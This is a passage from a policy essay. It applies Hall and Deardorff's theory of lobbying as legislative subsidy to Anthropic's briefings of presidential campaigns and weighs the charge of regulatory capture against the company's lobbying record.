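Briefings are closer to lobbying than to contributions, and the theory that fits them best comes from *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006). Studies had repeatedly found that lobbyists talked mostly to legislators who already agreed with them. Hall and Deardorff wanted to explain why, since lobbyists should spend their time on undecided legislators if they are paid to change minds.

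Hall and Deardorff argue that lobbyists mainly help their allies do more. A legislator cares about many issues and has too few staff and hours for all of them. A lobbyist works on one issue and can supply research, draft amendments and news of what other legislators intend. With that help, the legislator accomplishes more on an issue she already cared about, without selling favors or changing her mind.

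The effect depends on the form of the help. Suppose a senator's aide works 40 hours a week, 10 of them on AI and 30 on other subjects. A lobbyist saves the aide 8 hours by writing a speech the aide would have written anyway. If the senator's priorities stay the same, the aide will spend only 2 of those hours on AI and the other 6 on other subjects, so most of the lobbyist's help will support work on other issues.

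Now suppose the lobbyist provides an hour of expert help for every hour the aide spends on an AI bill. The aide's 10 hours produce 20 hours of work, and each further hour produces two. This makes AI the most productive use of the aide's time, so the office may well take hours away from other issues. Hall and Deardorff call this a matching grant, and they think most lobbying works this way, because only the legislator can introduce the bill and negotiate with colleagues.

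They expect lobbyists to give the most help to their strongest and most effective allies, and to leave opponents alone. Persuasion makes sense only when a legislator has weak views, a public vote is coming and the result is in doubt. Campaign contributions play a small part in the theory. A gift might confirm that the donor and the legislator want the same thing, or get a phone call returned.

Hall and Deardorff argue that such help makes the political system less equal. A legislator who takes it does nothing unethical and may represent her voters better, but groups that can afford lobbyists get more of their allies' effort than groups that can't. That objection applies to Anthropic's briefings too. Nurses or truck drivers may have views on AI as strong as Anthropic's, but they are unlikely to have someone paid $300,000 a year to explain those views to every campaign.

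The theory offers a way to test whether Anthropic engages candidates "on equal terms". If Anthropic behaves like an ordinary lobby, candidates who already favor AI safeguards will get follow-up calls and detailed drafts, while JD Vance will get one courtesy meeting. If Anthropic means what it says, it will put as much work into candidates who disagree with it. Counting the hours spent on each campaign might show the difference, which a list of first meetings would not.

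### What carries over to presidential candidates

All three works concern legislators, or in Fowler's case mostly legislators, and a presidential candidate differs from them in ways that matter.

The finding about donors and meetings probably applies in part to presidential campaigns, since a candidate has even less time to spare than a representative. AnthroPAC's gifts are too small to matter much, but a campaign might respond to the possibility of super PAC money from people around Anthropic as the House offices did to the word "donors". Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on presidential campaigns, and it would be hard to do because there are so few.

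The finding that a friendly representative brings no average gain in a company's share price applies least to presidents. One more friendly legislator among 535 in Congress can rarely do much for a company, but a president can do a great deal alone, as Anthropic learned from June's export controls. The finding is therefore weak evidence about the value of a friendly president, or of one who simply isn't hostile.

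The theory of lobbying as help fits best, at least at the start of the race. An early campaign is even shorter of staff and expertise than a congressional office, and it has to take positions on the full range of issues. There is also more room for persuasion than Hall and Deardorff found in Congress, where most legislators' positions are hard to change. Many Democratic contenders took a position on AI only this fall and may still change it.

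But the benefit of this work is much less certain than in Congress. A legislator can introduce a bill within a week, while a candidate can only promise to act if elected, and all but one will lose. Anthropic would be helping perhaps 20 campaigns to build a relationship with one future president, who would still be limited by the courts, Congress and events. None of the three works shows that a briefing ever changed a policy. The evidence supports the view that resources get a company heard by more senior people and help its allies do more, but nobody has measured what effect that has in a presidential campaign.

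### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics disagree about what Anthropic would use its influence for. David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, accused the company of regulatory capture, by which he meant frightening people about AI to get rules that would hurt startups. Freed suspects the aim is to shape regulation or stave it off. If Sacks is right, Anthropic should want strict rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow, whereas if it aims to stave off regulation, it should want weak rules or none.

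Some scholars define capture broadly enough to include both. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines it as any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, almost every company that lobbies is attempting capture, so the term is a much weaker accusation. It is more useful to ask which rules Anthropic wants and who would be worse off under them.

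On a podcast in May 2025, Sacks also called the network of AI safety advocates he thinks Anthropic belongs to "committed leftists" who wanted to give the government as much power as possible, according to a 2025 profile in Mint. This accusation is hard to reconcile with the charge of capture. A true believer in government power would want strict rules even if they hurt Anthropic, while a company seeking an advantage would want rules that hurt other companies more than itself. A company can employ both kinds of people, but evidence for one motive isn't evidence for the other.

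Sacks still worked at the venture capital firm Craft Ventures while advising Trump. Some officials questioned his motives over deals with Middle Eastern countries, which could invest in Craft's companies. An official close to him said that his ethics waivers showed no conflict. Because venture capital firms invest in startups, Sacks had a reason to oppose rules on startups, though what he said about Anthropic could still be right.

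There are good general reasons to worry about regulatory capture in AI. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that the danger is greater where technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies control most of the resources. Officials who realize how little they know ask experts, many of whom work for the companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that an AI regulator could be captured, even without corruption. But it points out that large technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out, and have more often exploited existing rules. It gives at least as much weight to the risk that other groups threatened by AI, such as lawyers, schools and the health care industry, could press a regulator to protect them.

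### Anthropic's record

Anthropic's behavior since 2025 is better evidence of its motives than either critic's suspicion. The table's second and third columns are inferences.

| What Anthropic did | Would it burden small rivals? | Would it help avoid regulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbied in 2025 against a 10-year ban on state AI laws | Possibly, since small companies struggle most with 50 sets of rules | No |
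| Supported SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law | Hardly, since its main duties fall on companies with over $500 million in revenue | No |
| Proposed a federal framework in June 2026 | Hardly, because of a similar test of size | No, since it would override state rules only with a strong federal law |
| Signed the White House accord in September 2026 | No | Possibly, since the accord is voluntary |
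| Reportedly promoted a weaker industry draft in October 2026 | Unclear | Yes, compared with its own framework |
| Asked for waiting periods and a power to stop training in November 2026 | Not directly, since they would mainly slow the leading companies | No |

Amodei replied to Sacks that SB 53 spares smaller companies, and the record supports him on startups. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Anthropic was already well above the law's revenue threshold when Newsom signed it in September 2025, so the company was asking for duties that it would have to meet itself. The record doesn't settle whether Sacks's charge holds for large rivals.

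The evidence from the 2025 fight over state laws is mixed. Albergotti noted that states had considered about 600 AI bills the previous year and enacted about 100, and a large company can afford the lawyers to deal with them. Sacks could argue that Anthropic defended a patchwork of laws that hurts startups. But most large AI companies wanted state laws blocked, which suggests that they did not see the patchwork as an advantage. Anthropic's later acceptance of a strong federal law in place of some state rules is also hard to reconcile with a plan to burden startups with paperwork.

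The October draft is the one serious piece of evidence for Freed's suspicion that Anthropic wants to stave off regulation. A company can call publicly for strong rules while its lobbyists settle for weak ones, and a weak federal law that overrides state laws may be worse for safety than no law. The claim that Anthropic backed the draft comes from one critic, Charlie Bullock of LawAI. Even if he is right, the company may have backed it because it thought nothing better could pass under Trump. Still, a presidential campaign should give more weight to the company's lobbying than to its chief executive's writing.

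The remaining interpretation is Freed's milder one, that Anthropic wants to shape regulation. The company hardly denies this, and its own framework is an attempt to do so. Whether this is objectionable depends on whether the rules would serve the public, which can't be judged from a company's motives.

Anthropic's best answer to the charge of self-interest is that it has acted against its own commercial interests. It opposed the president's AI policy when most of its competitors were courting him, and it put large government contracts at risk. In the profile that Mint carried, Amodei told The Wall Street Journal that the company would say what it believed "regardless of what the cost is". Earlier, in the summer of 2022, he held back an early version of Claude because he feared starting a dangerous race. OpenAI released ChatGPT soon afterward, and Anthropic had to catch up. That decision looks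 like a real sacrifice, and the company had no presidential program to promote at the time.

Albergotti suggested in May 2025 that Anthropic's opposition to Trump might benefit the company by helping it recruit researchers who saw the opposition as principled, and by leaving it better placed when the next president took office. The presidential engagement program, announced 16 months later, is consistent with that prediction, but also with the simpler explanation that Anthropic believes what it says and wants to convince the next president.

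The argument about expertise in *Law Proofing the Future* raises a more serious concern about the briefings than Sacks's theory about startups, because it doesn't require a bad motive. A candidate who learns about AI mainly from Anthropic may come to share the company's sense of which dangers matter, and may never notice what it left out. A campaign could protect itself in about a day by having its policy director take Anthropic's slides to a rival company and an unpaid academic critic before writing anything down.
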